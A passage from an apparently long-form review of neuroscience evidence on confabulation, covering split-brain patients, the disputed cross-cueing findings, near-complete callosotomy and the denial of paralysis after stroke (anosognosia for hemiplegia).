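Other evidence comes from people who struggle to revise a first impression. Brownell and colleagues gave patients with right-hemisphere damage pairs of sentences in which one sentence was misleading by itself. A sentence about a man forcing open a car window, for instance, suggests a theft until the next one mentions that he has lost his keys. The patients drew fewer correct conclusions than healthy people, and did worst when the misleading sentence came first. People who deny their own paralysis after right-hemisphere damage also provide evidence.

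Michael Miller and others found something similar when they told split-brain patients stories about people who meant to help or harm someone. The patients tended to judge by the apparent danger in the story, and learning what the character had intended did little to change their judgments. Marinsek and colleagues interpret these judgments as first guesses that the left hemisphere failed to revise. But Steckler, Hamlin and colleagues (2017), in *Moral judgement by the disconnected left and right cerebral hemispheres*, note that an area of the right hemisphere helps people reason about what others are thinking. A simpler explanation may be that the patients neglected intentions only because they couldn't use that area, whatever order they learned the facts in.

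A study by Tsujii and colleagues goes directly against the proposal. They used magnetic pulses to disrupt frontal areas on one side or the other while healthy people judged arguments whose logic conflicted with their beliefs. Disrupting the right side made beliefs matter more, and disrupting the left side removed their influence. If the right hemisphere keeps conclusions in line with what a person knows about the world, disrupting it should have made beliefs matter less. The findings are also close to the opposite of the Zambia result. Marinsek and colleagues call them the strongest evidence against their proposal, and suggest that the right hemisphere may also suppress information that is irrelevant to a task. With that addition, the account could explain either an increase or a decrease in the influence of beliefs, so it predicts less than it did before.

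In *Hemispheric lateralization in reasoning*, Turner, Marinsek and colleagues pooled brain-scan studies of reasoning in healthy adults and found mixed support for the interpreter model. They conclude that either the model needs revising for healthy adults or researchers need better ways to measure which hemisphere is doing the reasoning. The second option is reasonable, since more activity in one hemisphere can mean that it is working less efficiently. But if the measures are inadequate, the scans can't count as evidence for the model either.

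A further problem is that split-brain patients don't believe many strange things, though we would expect them to if the right hemisphere rejects bad explanations and surgery has disconnected it from the left. Marinsek and colleagues borrow an answer from the psychologist Max Coltheart, who thinks a delusion requires both an odd experience that calls for explanation and a failure to reject a bad explanation. On this view, split-brain patients fail to reject bad explanations but rarely have such experiences in daily life.

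In the laboratory, however, split-brain patients do encounter odd events. P.S.'s hand picked a shovel for no reason he knew of, yet he gave a sensible explanation and did not claim that someone else had taken over his arm. Something in his left hemisphere kept his explanations within ordinary bounds, and Marinsek and colleagues allow that the left hemisphere may have some capacity to evaluate hypotheses. They describe the hemispheres as having different tendencies, with neither ability wholly confined to one side. This is a much weaker claim than the earlier one that the left hemisphere is unique in interpreting the world.

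### A few unusual brains

Much of this evidence comes from very few people. Two patients took part in the original guessing experiment, and one each in the memory experiments of 1995 and the guessing experiment with faces. Reuter-Lorenz and Miller, in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Laterality*, name three patients, J.W., V.P. and D.R., and warn that each has a unique developmental and medical history, much as P.S. had. When the same few people take part in many experiments, a peculiarity of one brain can show up repeatedly and look like independent confirmation.

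Gazzaniga's side has two replies. The first is that each patient serves as his own control, because the same person takes the test with each hemisphere, on the same day and with the same motivation. This removes many differences between people, though it can't show whether the weaker hemisphere is weak in everyone. The second is that stroke patients show related patterns. Many of those with right-hemisphere damage can still draw simple inferences, which suggests that the left hemisphere is enough to draw them. This considerably broadens the evidence for an asymmetry in reasoning.

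The left hemisphere's tendency to infer causes and look for patterns is not further evidence for a system dedicated to explaining oneself. Goel (2014), in *Creative brains*, links the left prefrontal cortex to precise representations and to inference, and the right to vague or ambiguous representations that help people move between ideas. He treats the interpreter as part of this wider arrangement, a means of completing patterns. A patient with a general inference system on the left would choose the bonfire, look for order in random lights and give a sensible reason for picking a shovel, without needing a separate system to explain his own choice.

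A patient who could explain everything except her own behaviour would be evidence for a specialised interpreter, but such a patient may be hard to find. Damage to the left hemisphere often impairs speech, and we can't learn anything about an interpreter from a patient who can't explain herself because she can't speak.

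## Were the two hemispheres really cut off from each other?

P.S.'s remark about the chicken shed counts as a confabulation only if his speaking hemisphere had no information about the snow scene. That is likely, because surgeons had cut his whole corpus callosum. But information can also cross between the hemispheres by other routes, and some experiments suggest that more crosses this way than the classic descriptions allow.

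The meaning of P.S.'s answer depends on how much information, and what kind, could pass between his hemispheres. If he could have talked about the snow, he gave an odd reason for the shovel but wasn't guessing in ignorance. He still had to invent a use for the shovel if he knew only that something had appeared on the left.

### How information can still cross

Surgeons who cut the corpus callosum leave the structures beneath the cortex intact. One of these, the superior colliculus, combines visual information from both hemispheres and sends signals to both. De Haan and colleagues list such subcortical connections as one possible reason patients behave in a more unified way than one would expect after the operation.

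Brain scans offer some support for a partial connection. In *Interhemispheric functional connectivity*, Marcantoni, Piccolantonio and colleagues (2024) found that in patients with a cut corpus callosum, networks for basic sensation were often active on both sides of the brain, while networks in areas that combine information were often active on only one. This is weak evidence that the hemispheres share content, such as what a picture shows, because a shared signal from lower in the brain could make activity on both sides rise and fall together without carrying that information.

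Information about position seems to cross between the hemispheres more easily than information about content. In a 1988 chapter, Gazzaniga described what crosses as limited to crude spatial information and attentional processes. In one experiment, P.S. and J.W. responded faster to a target when a cue had indicated where it would appear, even when using the cue required information from both halves of the visual field. So P.S., the man who talked about the chicken shed, probably did have some information passing between his hemispheres, but it concerned where to look.

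A patient can also pass information from one hemisphere to the other through his own behaviour, which researchers call cross-cueing. De Haan and colleagues describe an overt example from a study by MacKay and MacKay, who flashed a digit to the right hemisphere of a patient called Joe. Joe guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the next guess should be higher or lower, until he said the right number. His speaking hemisphere could apparently get the answer by watching the hand. De Haan and colleagues note that Joe may instead have known the digit all along, and that the game helped him find the word.

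Cueing can also be invisible to the experimenter. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient known as L.B., who could name any number from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left. He took longer for larger numbers, and the delay grew linearly. L.B. said he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out". The experimenters could not tell whether a slight muscle movement had marked the right number or a signal had crossed inside his brain.

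Counting doesn't explain every case. Johnson (1980) tested four split-brain patients, three of whom could say aloud which category, such as "odd" or "even", an item on their left belonged to. All four sorted items as quickly on the left as on the right, though a strategy like L.B.'s should have slowed them down on the left. Their ability to name items on the left varied, however, so some speaking hemispheres can evidently get a rough category without reliably getting the name.

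### Two patients who could answer with either hand

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) made the strongest challenge to the classic picture in *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness*. They tested two patients, DDC and DDV, and scans confirmed that surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in both. The patients had to detect and locate things, match their orientation, match pictures, and match pictures to words. An eye tracker checked that they kept looking at the centre of the screen. They answered with the left hand, with the right hand or aloud.

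On the classic account, a patient should do well only when the hemisphere that received the picture also controls the response. Pinto and his colleagues did not find this pattern in any task. The patients could tell when something appeared anywhere in the visual field, and they judged its location, orientation and identity well above chance, regardless of how they responded.

The side on which a picture appeared still mattered a lot. According to de Haan and colleagues, one patient was much better at matching pictures to a sample when they appeared on the left, and far better at matching them to a word when they appeared on the right. The patients also could not compare things across the midline. DDC could not say whether two shapes were the same when one appeared on each side of the dot.

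The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness?*, quotes the researchers' summary of what the patients reported. Both said they could see their entire visual field and control their entire body, and neither had noticed any change in the unity of their consciousness since the operation. Pinto and his colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

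### The reply from Gazzaniga's side

Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga answered in 2017 that cross-cueing could produce the same results, and they expanded on this with two colleagues in the 2018 letter. Patients like DDC and DDV had lived with a divided brain for many years, which gave them plenty of time to learn to cue this way. A tiny movement of the eyes or face could signal to the other hemisphere where something had appeared, though it would be much harder to signal what it was.

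Volz and colleagues say that this is the pattern in Pinto's data, where a patient could report the location of a stimulus across the divide but not its identity. But the 2017 paper's own summary reports that identity was also well above chance. Both may be partly right, because the large gap between left and right in matching pictures to words suggests that identity did reach speech from the left side, but in a degraded form.

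Response times would help settle how information from the left visual field reached the left hemisphere. In experiments by Gazzaniga and Steven Hillyard, patients who had to say which of two numbers had appeared took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer when the number was on the left. Pinto and his colleagues did not report response times for their experiments with spoken answers.

Volz and colleagues also explain why experimenters can't attribute everything the left hand does to the right hemisphere. When J.W. received "arrow" in one hemisphere and "bow" in the other, his left hand drew a bow and arrow, so he seemed to have combined the words. But with "hot" and "dog", he drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, and never drew the food. His left hemisphere could apparently control his left hand too, so he drew both words without combining them.

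In *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) reply that patients don't need to develop elaborate cues, because they can move their eyes freely in daily life. They estimate that a cue probably carries no more than one bit, enough to choose between two options. L.B.'s case is a problem for that estimate, because picking one of eight numbers takes three bits. If he was cueing himself, a cue can carry considerably more than one bit.

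They also ran two new experiments with DDC. In one, he saw two shapes for 0.12 seconds, said whether they were the same, and rated his confidence. When both shapes were on the same side, he beat chance and was more accurate when he was more confident. When they were on opposite sides, he did no better than guessing. Yet he was highly confident on 52% of the opposite-side trials, against 21% of the same-side trials, and he said the opposite-side trials were much easier.

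Of all the findings in the dispute, this one is closest to the chicken-shed case, because DDC didn't know the answer and didn't notice that he didn't know. But he wasn't explaining an action, so an interpreter that accounts for behaviour has no obvious role here. The shapes on opposite sides were nearer the centre of his vision, which makes the task easier for healthy people, and this seems to have raised his confidence. The result also weakens Pinto and his colleagues' 2017 argument, which took high confidence as a sign that a patient had consciously perceived something.

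In the other experiment, DDC saw a square or a circle, then a question mark or an "X", and had to report the shape if a question mark appeared. He was right 68.7% of the time when the question mark and the shape were on opposite sides, and 58.7% when they were on the same side. Pinto and his colleagues call this "almost perfect recollection", which overstates the result, since someone who recognised the question mark but had no idea of the shape would be right about half the time. Choosing between a square and a circle also takes only one bit, so the result can't rule out cueing even on their own estimate. They reasonably object that a patient would notice himself using such a strategy, and none has mentioned one.

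### One mind or two?

De Haan, Pinto, Volz, Hillyard and their colleagues agree that the evidence cannot yet show whether a split brain contains one conscious agent or two. In *Consciousness after split-brain surgery*, Schechter and Bayne (2021) are also uncertain about DDC and suggest that a split-brain patient's consciousness may be partly unified.

Whether the two hemispheres were really cut off from each other matters less to the question of explanation than one might expect. A single person might experience both sides of the visual field but have trouble putting what is on the left into words. He could then point to the correct card and still give a spoken reason that leaves out why he pointed to it. If P.S. was like this, he was not one mind inventing motives for another, but his explanation was just as disconnected from the snow scene, provided the scene had no effect on what he said.

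The one-mind view matters for Gazzaniga's theory, in which the interpreter explains behaviour that began in processes it cannot access. If a single agent chose the shovel but the reason never reached speech, the patient's failure to give that reason looks more like a difficulty in reporting.

### A centimetre of fibres

All of this concerns patients whose corpus callosum is completely cut. Some older reports lack a scan to confirm that, and a new group of patients shows why a scan matters. One of them, BT, was due to have a complete cut. Miller told UC Santa Barbara, his university, that the surgeon stopped early because an artery in the area was becoming congested. This left about a centimetre of fibres at the back, in the splenium.

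Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, compared BT with three patients who had complete callosotomies. They expected BT to share visual information between his hemispheres but not touch or language, yet he made only two mistakes in all the tests. The others mostly did well when a task involved one hemisphere and badly when information had to cross. When the experimenter touched one of TJ's hands, for example, she could show where on all 26 trials using the same hand, but on only 4 of 30 using the other, which is no better than guessing.

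Santander, Bekir and colleagues analysed brain scans for *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, also from 2025, and found that patients with some fibres left still had widespread links in activity between the hemispheres. Only complete cuts caused sweeping disruption. So the hemispheres of someone whose surgery was nearly complete may not be disconnected at all, and in that case his invented reasons would be poor evidence for an interpreter. When LeDoux and colleagues tested P.S., doctors did not yet have MRI scanners to confirm the surgical account of his operation.

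Bekir and colleagues think their results count against Pinto's claim that patients can respond to either side with either hand. All four patients had intact subcortical pathways, but only BT passed every test, so those pathways evidently weren't enough to pass them all. But the numbers are small. Patient NR named three of five objects in his left hand, when guessing would have given one on average. The researchers counted this as a failure because it just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.058), but five trials are too few to distinguish no transfer from a modest amount.

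The time since surgery also differs. Bekir and colleagues tested the patients with complete cuts between six months and three years after surgery, while DDC and DDV had their surgery decades before Pinto tested them. Patients may slowly get better at using whatever routes remain between the hemispheres, in which case both groups of researchers could be right about their own patients. P.S. is closer to Bekir's patients, because LeDoux and colleagues published their tests of him the year after his surgery, when he had had little time to improve.

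TJ also made up a new explanation for a failure. She could not arrange coloured blocks into even a simple square with her right hand, and she said that something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then copied most of the patterns quickly. Bekir and colleagues suggest that the interpreter may have been at work, but admit that this is an anecdote. It is fairly weak evidence, since TJ had noticed that she was failing and guessed the wrong cause, as anyone might who didn't know which hemisphere is better with blocks.

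### Which made-up reasons still count

Most of this evidence does not undermine the case for treating the chicken-shed answer as confabulation. To explain the shovel, P.S. needed to know what the snow scene showed, not just where it had appeared, and the meaning of a detailed picture is the kind of information that crosses least well between the hemispheres. A similar argument applies to the answers to the command "walk".

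"Laugh" is a weaker case, because amusement might spread between the hemispheres as V.P.'s fear seems to have done. The patient would then have been guessing at the source of a feeling he really had. J.W.'s "Pink is a nice color" is weaker still, because the hidden word had already guided his right hand, so some trace of it had probably crossed to the left hemisphere.

A patient's statement that he saw nothing doesn't prove that he knew nothing about what he was shown. De Haan and colleagues suggest that patients who said this in the early tests may have meant that they could not identify or name what they saw. A modern experimenter would have to measure what reaches speech, using the same pictures that she later uses to prompt actions. On separate trials, she could make the patient choose aloud between the possible pictures, even if he insists he is guessing. She would need about 200 trials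 to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a patient who is right 60% of the time from one who is right half the time.

The experimenter would also need a scan showing that no callosal fibres remain, an eye tracker, sensors on the muscles of the face and hands, and a record of response times. A large set of pictures would be better than two, because a small cue can be enough to decide between two. Without these controls, it would not be informative to change the hidden picture while the action stays the same and see whether the explanation changes.

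The most interesting patient might be one who identifies the hidden picture correctly 60% of the time when forced to guess, but whose explanations never vary with the picture. Information about the picture would have reached his speech without affecting his explanations, which would be a problem for the view that patients reason sensibly from whatever they know. But people seldom volunteer a hunch that weak, so the experimenter would have to offer him a set of reasons, one fitting each hidden picture, and make him pick one.

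## What does denial of paralysis show?

P.S. gave a wrong reason for picking the shovel because the half of his brain that spoke probably knew nothing about the snow scene. People who deny that they are paralysed do not lack information in this way. Typically, a stroke in the right hemisphere has paralysed the left arm. The arm lies in plain view in the patient's lap, yet the patient says there is nothing wrong with it. The corpus callosum and the left hemisphere, where Gazzaniga places the interpreter, are usually still there.

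Clinicians call the denial of paralysis on one side of the body anosognosia for hemiplegia. It adds to the split-brain cases because patients keep denying the paralysis despite evidence that everyone else present can see.

### What patients say

The neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word "anosognosia" in 1914 for two patients who were paralysed on the left after a stroke and seemed not to know it. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (Simioni, Basilico and Gandola, 2025) reports that he already wondered whether only damage to the right hemisphere could cause it. He also suspected that some patients were protecting themselves. *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* (Gainotti, 2026) recounts that some of Babinski's patients had dreaded for years the impairment they now ignored.

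Blakeslee (2005), in *Discovering That Denial of Paralysis Is Not Just a Problem*, describes the neuroscientist Anna Berti asking a patient whether she can raise her left arm. The patient says yes, but her arm doesn't move. Berti asks whether she is raising it now, and the patient again says yes. Other patients make bolder claims. Shreeve (1995), in *The Brain That Misplaced Its Body*, tells of William O. Douglas, a US Supreme Court justice who had a right-hemisphere stroke in 1974. When asked about his left leg, Douglas said he had lately been kicking 40-yard field goals with it.

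Patients do not deny their paralysis consistently. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, note that a patient may acknowledge the paralysis and then deny it moments later, or admit that the hand is hard to move but claim to manage everyday tasks without trouble. Some deny the paralysis aloud yet behave as if they knew about it.

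Clinicians often score denial of paralysis from 0 to 3, on a scale that Edoardo Bisiach and others published in 1986. A patient who mentions the paralysis when asked a general question about his health scores 0, and one who mentions it only when asked about the strength of his limbs scores 1. He scores 2 if he admits it only after the doctor has demonstrated it, and 3 if he never does. A score of 1 may not indicate denial, since a patient in pain may just have had something more pressing to talk about. Simioni and colleagues report that published rates after right-hemisphere damage run from 13% to 58%, but from 10% to 32% in studies that leave out patients who score 1.

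Denial of paralysis usually fades. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (Pacella, Foulon and colleagues, 2019) cites rates after right-hemisphere damage of 32% in the very acute phase, 18% within the first week and 5% at six months.

### Denials and excuses

These patients both deny the paralysis and give reasons why the limb didn't move, and the two are easy to confuse. Shreeve describes Mrs. M., 76, who told the neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran that she could use both hands. He asked her to point at a student with her left hand, and she didn't move. When he asked why, she hesitated and said, "Because I didn't want to."

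She first denied the paralysis and then made an excuse for not moving her arm. Only the excuse resembles the chicken-shed answer, because it explains something. An onlooker who saw the arm stay still and knew nothing about the stroke might have guessed the same thing.

Denial of paralysis and false explanations for it can each occur without the other. When Ramachandran's patients failed at a task that needed two hands, some blamed arthritis or said they had never been very ambidextrous. Sometimes they stayed silent, still believing they could use both hands but offering no explanation for the failure. Beccherle and colleagues describe patients who agree that something is wrong with the arm but blame an old operation or worn joints. These patients explain the weakness falsely without really denying it, and clinicians have suggested giving them a score of 1.5.

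A theory of why patients deny their paralysis must still account for their excuses. Some patients' silence is also a problem for Gazzaniga. If the left hemisphere had a constant drive to interpret, a patient who had just failed to tie a shoelace in front of a doctor should have said something about it.

### The general and the anomaly detector

Ramachandran rejected two older explanations of denial. The first was that it is a Freudian defence against terrible news, but people paralysed on the right by a left-hemisphere stroke should need that defence just as much, and they rarely deny their condition. The second was neglect, in which a patient with right-hemisphere damage ignores things on the left, such as the food on that side of the plate. But a patient with neglect will usually acknowledge an object once someone points it out, while a patient with anosognosia disputes the paralysis even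 then. Gainotti adds that patients still deny their weakness when doctors show them the paralysed arm on their right side.

Ramachandran tested whether patients who denied their paralysis knew about it but wouldn't say so. He offered three of them a choice between a small box of candy for completing a one-handed task, such as screwing a large nut onto a bolt, and a bigger box for a two-handed one, such as tying a bow. Two other stroke patients, who had left-sided paralysis and neglect but no denial, chose the one-handed task without hesitating. By Shreeve's count, the patients with denial chose the two-handed task on 15 of 16 trials, even after failing at it.

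The patients' choice is better evidence than an interview, because someone who privately knew she had one working hand would have taken the easy prize. The result may not hold for all patients, though. The neuropsychologist Gianna Cocchini contrasts Ramachandran's result with later work in which patients who denied their paralysis avoided activities that would be dangerous for them. Losing a box of candy matters little, so the choice may not have revealed whatever knowledge the patients had. One of Ramachandran's patients failed to tie a lace but later told a student that she had done it "with both hands". Ramachandran thought this detail showed that she had some knowledge of her paralysis, because people with two good hands don't usually mention using both.

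He also borrowed a procedure from Bisiach, who had poured cold water into the left ear of a woman who thought her paralysed arm was her mother's. For a while, she agreed that the arm was hers. The water stimulates the balance organs, which connect to the parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain that these strokes often damage. Mrs. M. had said that her left hand was her son's, but with cold water in her ear she correctly said that the arm was her own and had been paralysed for several days. Some hours later she was denying this again and didn't remember having admitted it.

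Mrs. M.'s brain had therefore been recording the paralysis all along. The water may have revived her attention to the left side of her body, some process that checks beliefs, or both.

Ramachandran's theory is that processes in the left hemisphere treat conflicting evidence as a general with a settled battle plan might treat a late scout's report, by ignoring it or making it fit. Processes in the right hemisphere act as an "anomaly detector", which a 1996 abstract also calls a "devil's advocate", and force a new plan when the conflict passes a threshold (Ramachandran, 1996). On this theory, a right-hemisphere stroke disables the detector, so patients can go on believing that a paralysed arm works.

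This is an early version of the division of labour that Marinsek and colleagues later proposed for reasoning in general. Its weak point is how general the detector is meant to be. Ramachandran thought it might cover much more than the body, because patients with right-hemisphere damage often seem unmoved by other bad news. But patients can be unaware of one disability and fully aware of another. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* cites a study by Jehkonen and others of 57 people with recent right-hemisphere strokes. Ten knew they were weak on one side but not that they had neglect, and two knew about the neglect but not the weakness. If a single detector had failed, they should have been unaware of both. Giving each kind of deficit its own detector or threshold could rescue the theory, but would bring it close to the view that each ability has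 its own monitoring.

### Intending to move

Motor theories start from how people normally know they have moved. When someone decides to raise an arm, the motor system prepares a command and predicts what the movement will feel like. The brain then compares the prediction with the signals that come back. If they match, the person feels the arm go up, and if they don't, he notices that something went wrong.

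Suppose a stroke patient can still intend and predict a movement but can no longer compare the prediction with what happened. She intends to raise her arm, predicts the movement and never registers that the prediction failed. She then has something like the experience of having moved, and when Berti's patient says yes, she is sincerely reporting that experience. Berti, Garbarini and Pia defend a theory of this kind in *Action Generation, Intention, and Agency in Motor and Body Awareness Deficits* (2015). It goes back to a 2005 paper in *Science* by Berti and others, which associated denial with damage to the lateral premotor cortex, an area involved in preparing movements.

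According to a rival motor theory, the patient no longer forms the intention to move. Without that intention, there is no prediction of movement for the still arm to contradict. Vuilleumier (2004) discusses this possibility in *Anosognosia*.

In *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues (2012) tested whether patients with anosognosia still plan movements of the paralysed hand. When a healthy person draws straight lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines bulge into ovals because the two movement plans interfere. The experimenters asked patients to draw lines with the good hand while drawing circles with the paralysed one. The lines became ovals, although only one hand was moving. A patient who was just telling the doctor a story would have no reason to draw distorted lines. Her brain must have planned the circles, which counts against the missing-intention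 theory. Beccherle and colleagues interpret the result a little more cautiously, as showing that patients can still imagine the movement.

Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008), in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, tested whether an intention to move can override what patients see. They studied four paralysed patients with anosognosia and four without, using a rubber hand to give false visual feedback about the paralysed arm. Patients either intended to move the hand themselves, expected an experimenter to move it, or expected no movement. Those with anosognosia were more likely to claim that a motionless hand had moved when they had intended to move it than in the other two conditions. Those without anosognosia made no such claims in any condition.

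Each group had only four patients. The researchers report a rank test with U = 16 and P < 0.001. If they compared one score per patient, 16 is the highest possible value and means that every patient with anosognosia scored above every patient without it. But there are only 70 ways to pick four people out of eight, so the probability of a perfect separation by chance is 1 in 70, or about 0.014. The published P value therefore looks too small. The pattern is still clear, and the errors depended on intention, which makes them hard to attribute to poor eyesight or a general habit of saying yes.

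The motor theory explains why patients say "I raised it" better than it explains their other claims. Patients also claim that they can walk as they always have, even when they aren't trying to walk, and they keep believing this when doctors tell them otherwise. By comparison, most amputees feel a phantom arm, sometimes vividly, but know that the arm is gone.

### Why one fault may not be enough

The comparison with amputees is the main reason to think that denial of paralysis requires two faults, as delusions do on Coltheart's account. The first fault hides the paralysis or makes the patient feel that the arm is moving. It might be loss of feeling in the arm, neglect of the left side or an error in comparing intended with actual movement. The second fault, which amputees don't have, stops the patient from rejecting the resulting belief.

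Theories of this kind explain why no single symptom predicts denial. Vuilleumier concludes that loss of feeling, which clinicians have suspected since Babinski, isn't sufficient to cause it. Neglect isn't sufficient either, since the two patients who took the one-handed task had it. *The ABCs of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, a summary for clinicians of a 2010 study by Vuilleumier and others, describes his proposal that denial arises when several such losses combine with failures in forming and checking beliefs.

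A theory that allows any first fault could fit any patient. It is testable only if the second fault also has effects elsewhere, such as difficulty giving up other mistaken beliefs. Pacella and colleagues cite experiments in which patients with anosognosia had difficulty updating beliefs, taking another person's perspective and telling what was real from what they had imagined, none of which is part of controlling movement.

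In their own study, they looked for the same combination in the anatomy, using brain scans from 174 people with right-hemisphere strokes and a paralysed or nearly paralysed left arm. Of these, 95 scored 2 or 3 on Bisiach's scale and 79 scored 0. The researchers estimated which long-distance fibres each patient's stroke had cut, then compared the groups, allowing for age, lesion size, neglect, memory span and other differences.

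Denial went with damage to three networks within the right hemisphere:

| Network | What the researchers think it contributes |
|---|---|
| Premotor loop | monitoring movements and learning from failed ones |
| Limbic system | beliefs and memories about oneself |
| Ventral attention network | noticing that a sign of paralysis matters |

They compared statistical models using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model accounts for the data than another. A model with just the patients' clinical details improved only slightly when they added damage to any one of the brain regions they had singled out, such as the insula (factors of 1.2 to 3.2), but greatly when they added any one of four cut fibre tracts (180 to 571). The best model combined all the tracts with all the regions. Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*,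 took a similar approach with a separate group of patients.

These results make it unlikely that denial comes from damage to a single part of the brain. They are weaker evidence about what each network does, because the researchers took those roles from earlier research and did not measure belief updating in their own patients. The researchers also inferred which fibres were cut from the position of each lesion, and 85% of the scans were CT, which shows less detail than MRI. The patients with denial were on average about five weeks past their stroke, when many people have recovered their awareness, so the results probably apply best to cases where denial persists.

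### Is the interpreter cut off?

Daini (2019), in *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients*, links these patients directly to Gazzaniga's theory. She asks why unawareness of disability most often follows damage to the right hemisphere, even though scans of healthy people judging themselves show mostly left-hemisphere activity.

Daini proposes that the interpreter in the left hemisphere is intact but no longer receives what the right hemisphere processes. Damage on the left breaks connections only within that hemisphere, while damage on the right also disrupts communication between the hemispheres, even if it spares the corpus callosum. The patient with a paralysed arm would then be in much the same position as P.S., with a working interpreter that gets no information from the right hemisphere. Daini says the theory still needs validating.

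In the 1960s, the neurologist Norman Geschwind suggested that denial results from a disconnection that leaves the speaking left hemisphere to guess. Adair (1997), in *Anosognosia*, reports a direct test of this idea during the Wada procedure, in which doctors inject a barbiturate into the artery that supplies one side of the brain, usually before epilepsy surgery. The drug briefly shuts down that hemisphere and paralyses the opposite arm. While the right hemisphere was shut down, the experimenters gave the left hemisphere explicit information about the weak arm. If the patients had simply lacked this information, receiving it should have corrected them, but it made no difference in 19 of 32 patients.

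If patients use general reasoning to fill gaps, their accounts should improve as soon as they get the missing facts, but in most of these patients they did not. This result is less damaging to Daini's theory, because she could reply that a drugged right hemisphere disturbs the left in other ways besides depriving it of information. But her theory would then no longer be only about missing information. The four tracts in the 174-patient study also fit her theory poorly, since they all run within the right hemisphere and not across to the left. Daini allows for damage of that kind, but this makes her theory difficult to refute.

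### Patients who cannot answer

All this assumes that denial is specific to right-hemisphere damage. But denial after a left-hemisphere stroke may go undetected, because such strokes often damage speech, and a patient who can't speak can't tell a doctor that his arm is fine.

In *Anosognosia for motor impairment following left brain damage*, Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2009) examined patients' awareness of their motor impairment with a test that needs little language. The patient looks at drawings of tasks that take two hands or two feet and marks on a scale how well he could do each one. A caregiver rates him on the same tasks, and a large gap between the ratings indicates that he is unaware of the problem. Some drawings show tasks with an obvious answer, to identify patients who haven't understood the test.

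Simioni and colleagues studied 42 patients with left-hemisphere damage. They had to exclude 22 from an ordinary interview but only 12 from the drawing test. They identified 2 of the 20 interviewed patients (10%) as unaware, compared with 12 of the 30 who took the drawing test (40%).

The interview's reliance on speech explains only part of that jump. If the 20 patients who managed the interview were among the 30 who took the drawing test, the test added ten people. All ten would have to be unaware of their paralysis to account for the whole rise from two cases to twelve. More probably, the drawing test also identified some patients who had seemed aware in the interview. It covers particular tasks, which may reveal overconfidence that the question "can you move your arm?" does not, so the 40% shouldn't be compared with interview rates for right-hemisphere patients.

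The Wada test avoids the problem by shutting down each hemisphere in turn in the same person. Simioni and colleagues cite an early study of eight patients in which all were aware of the weakness after the left hemisphere was suppressed and none were after the right. The later studies they cite found a smaller gap or none. Unawareness followed suppression of the right hemisphere in 94% and the left in 86% in one study, 80% and 59% in another, and 66% for both sides in a third. Loss of speech did not fully account for the pattern. *Dissociation of anosognosia for hemiplegia and aphasia during left-hemisphere anesthesia* (1995) used videotapes of 54 patients and found that denial and loss of speech could occur separately.

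Some researchers think that the left-hemisphere cases are people whose hemispheres have reversed roles. Baier and others scanned a right-handed woman with severe denial, a large left-hemisphere lesion and normal speech, and found that she used her right hemisphere for language. But she was the only severe case among 66 patients. If reversal were the usual explanation, we would expect denial to be linked to handedness, but Pedersen and others found that 95% of patients were right-handed whether or not they denied their weakness.

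The objection is therefore partly right. Denial is more common after right-hemisphere damage, as Gainotti also concludes, but it isn't rare enough after left-hemisphere damage to support a strict division in which the left hemisphere produces explanations and the right checks them. In the most recent comparison of lesions, a review of 25 studies, Simioni and colleagues found that the damaged areas in left-hemisphere patients overlapped substantially with the mirror-image areas on the right. They could only describe the overlap, though, because nobody has yet compared large groups of left-hemisphere patients with and without denial.

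### No error signal, or one that is ignored

Split-brain patients explain their actions about as well as an onlooker who couldn't see the hidden picture. Patients with anosognosia do worse than an onlooker, because anyone watching Berti's patient can tell that the arm hasn't moved. Ordinary reasoning from incomplete information can account for the split-brain patient's answer about the chicken shed, but it can't by itself account for the denial of paralysis. Some check that would normally have corrected the patient must have failed.

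Some patients seem to be unaware of their paralysis because they receive no error signal. Beccherle and colleagues describe patients who don't know they are paralysed until they try to do something, and then realise at once. Among the 13 patients in Adair's experiment who discovered their weakness, trying to move the arm seemed to matter more than looking at it. Gainotti's review of treatments reports that lasting improvements tend to come from having patients compare what they meant to do with what they did, or watch themselves on video. The process that produces these patients' accounts of themselves appears to work once it has the right input.

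Other patients get the error signal, but it makes no difference. They watch their laces stay untied, and the doctor lifts their arm and lets it drop, but they still score 3. Gainotti suggests that some of this denial is motivated. He mentions a patient whose awareness improved with video feedback, but who found this so distressing that he tried to avoid more of the treatment. Critical comments such as "This is wrong" also improved patients' awareness, while praise did not. This fits the theory that denial is motivated, since criticism has an emotional effect. It fits the theory that patients lack an error signal equally well, since the criticism supplies one.

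Neither kind of failure requires a system that invents things. Until the stroke, "my left arm works" was true, and the patient only has to go on believing it. The excuses then follow by ordinary reasoning. A patient who is sure her arm works, and notices that it didn't point when the doctor asked, might well conclude that she hadn't wanted to point. If so, the excuses should stop when the belief does, and Mrs. M.'s case is a small piece of evidence that they do. While the cold water was working, she said that her arm was paralysed, not that she hadn't felt like moving it.

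## What does Korsakoff syndrome show?

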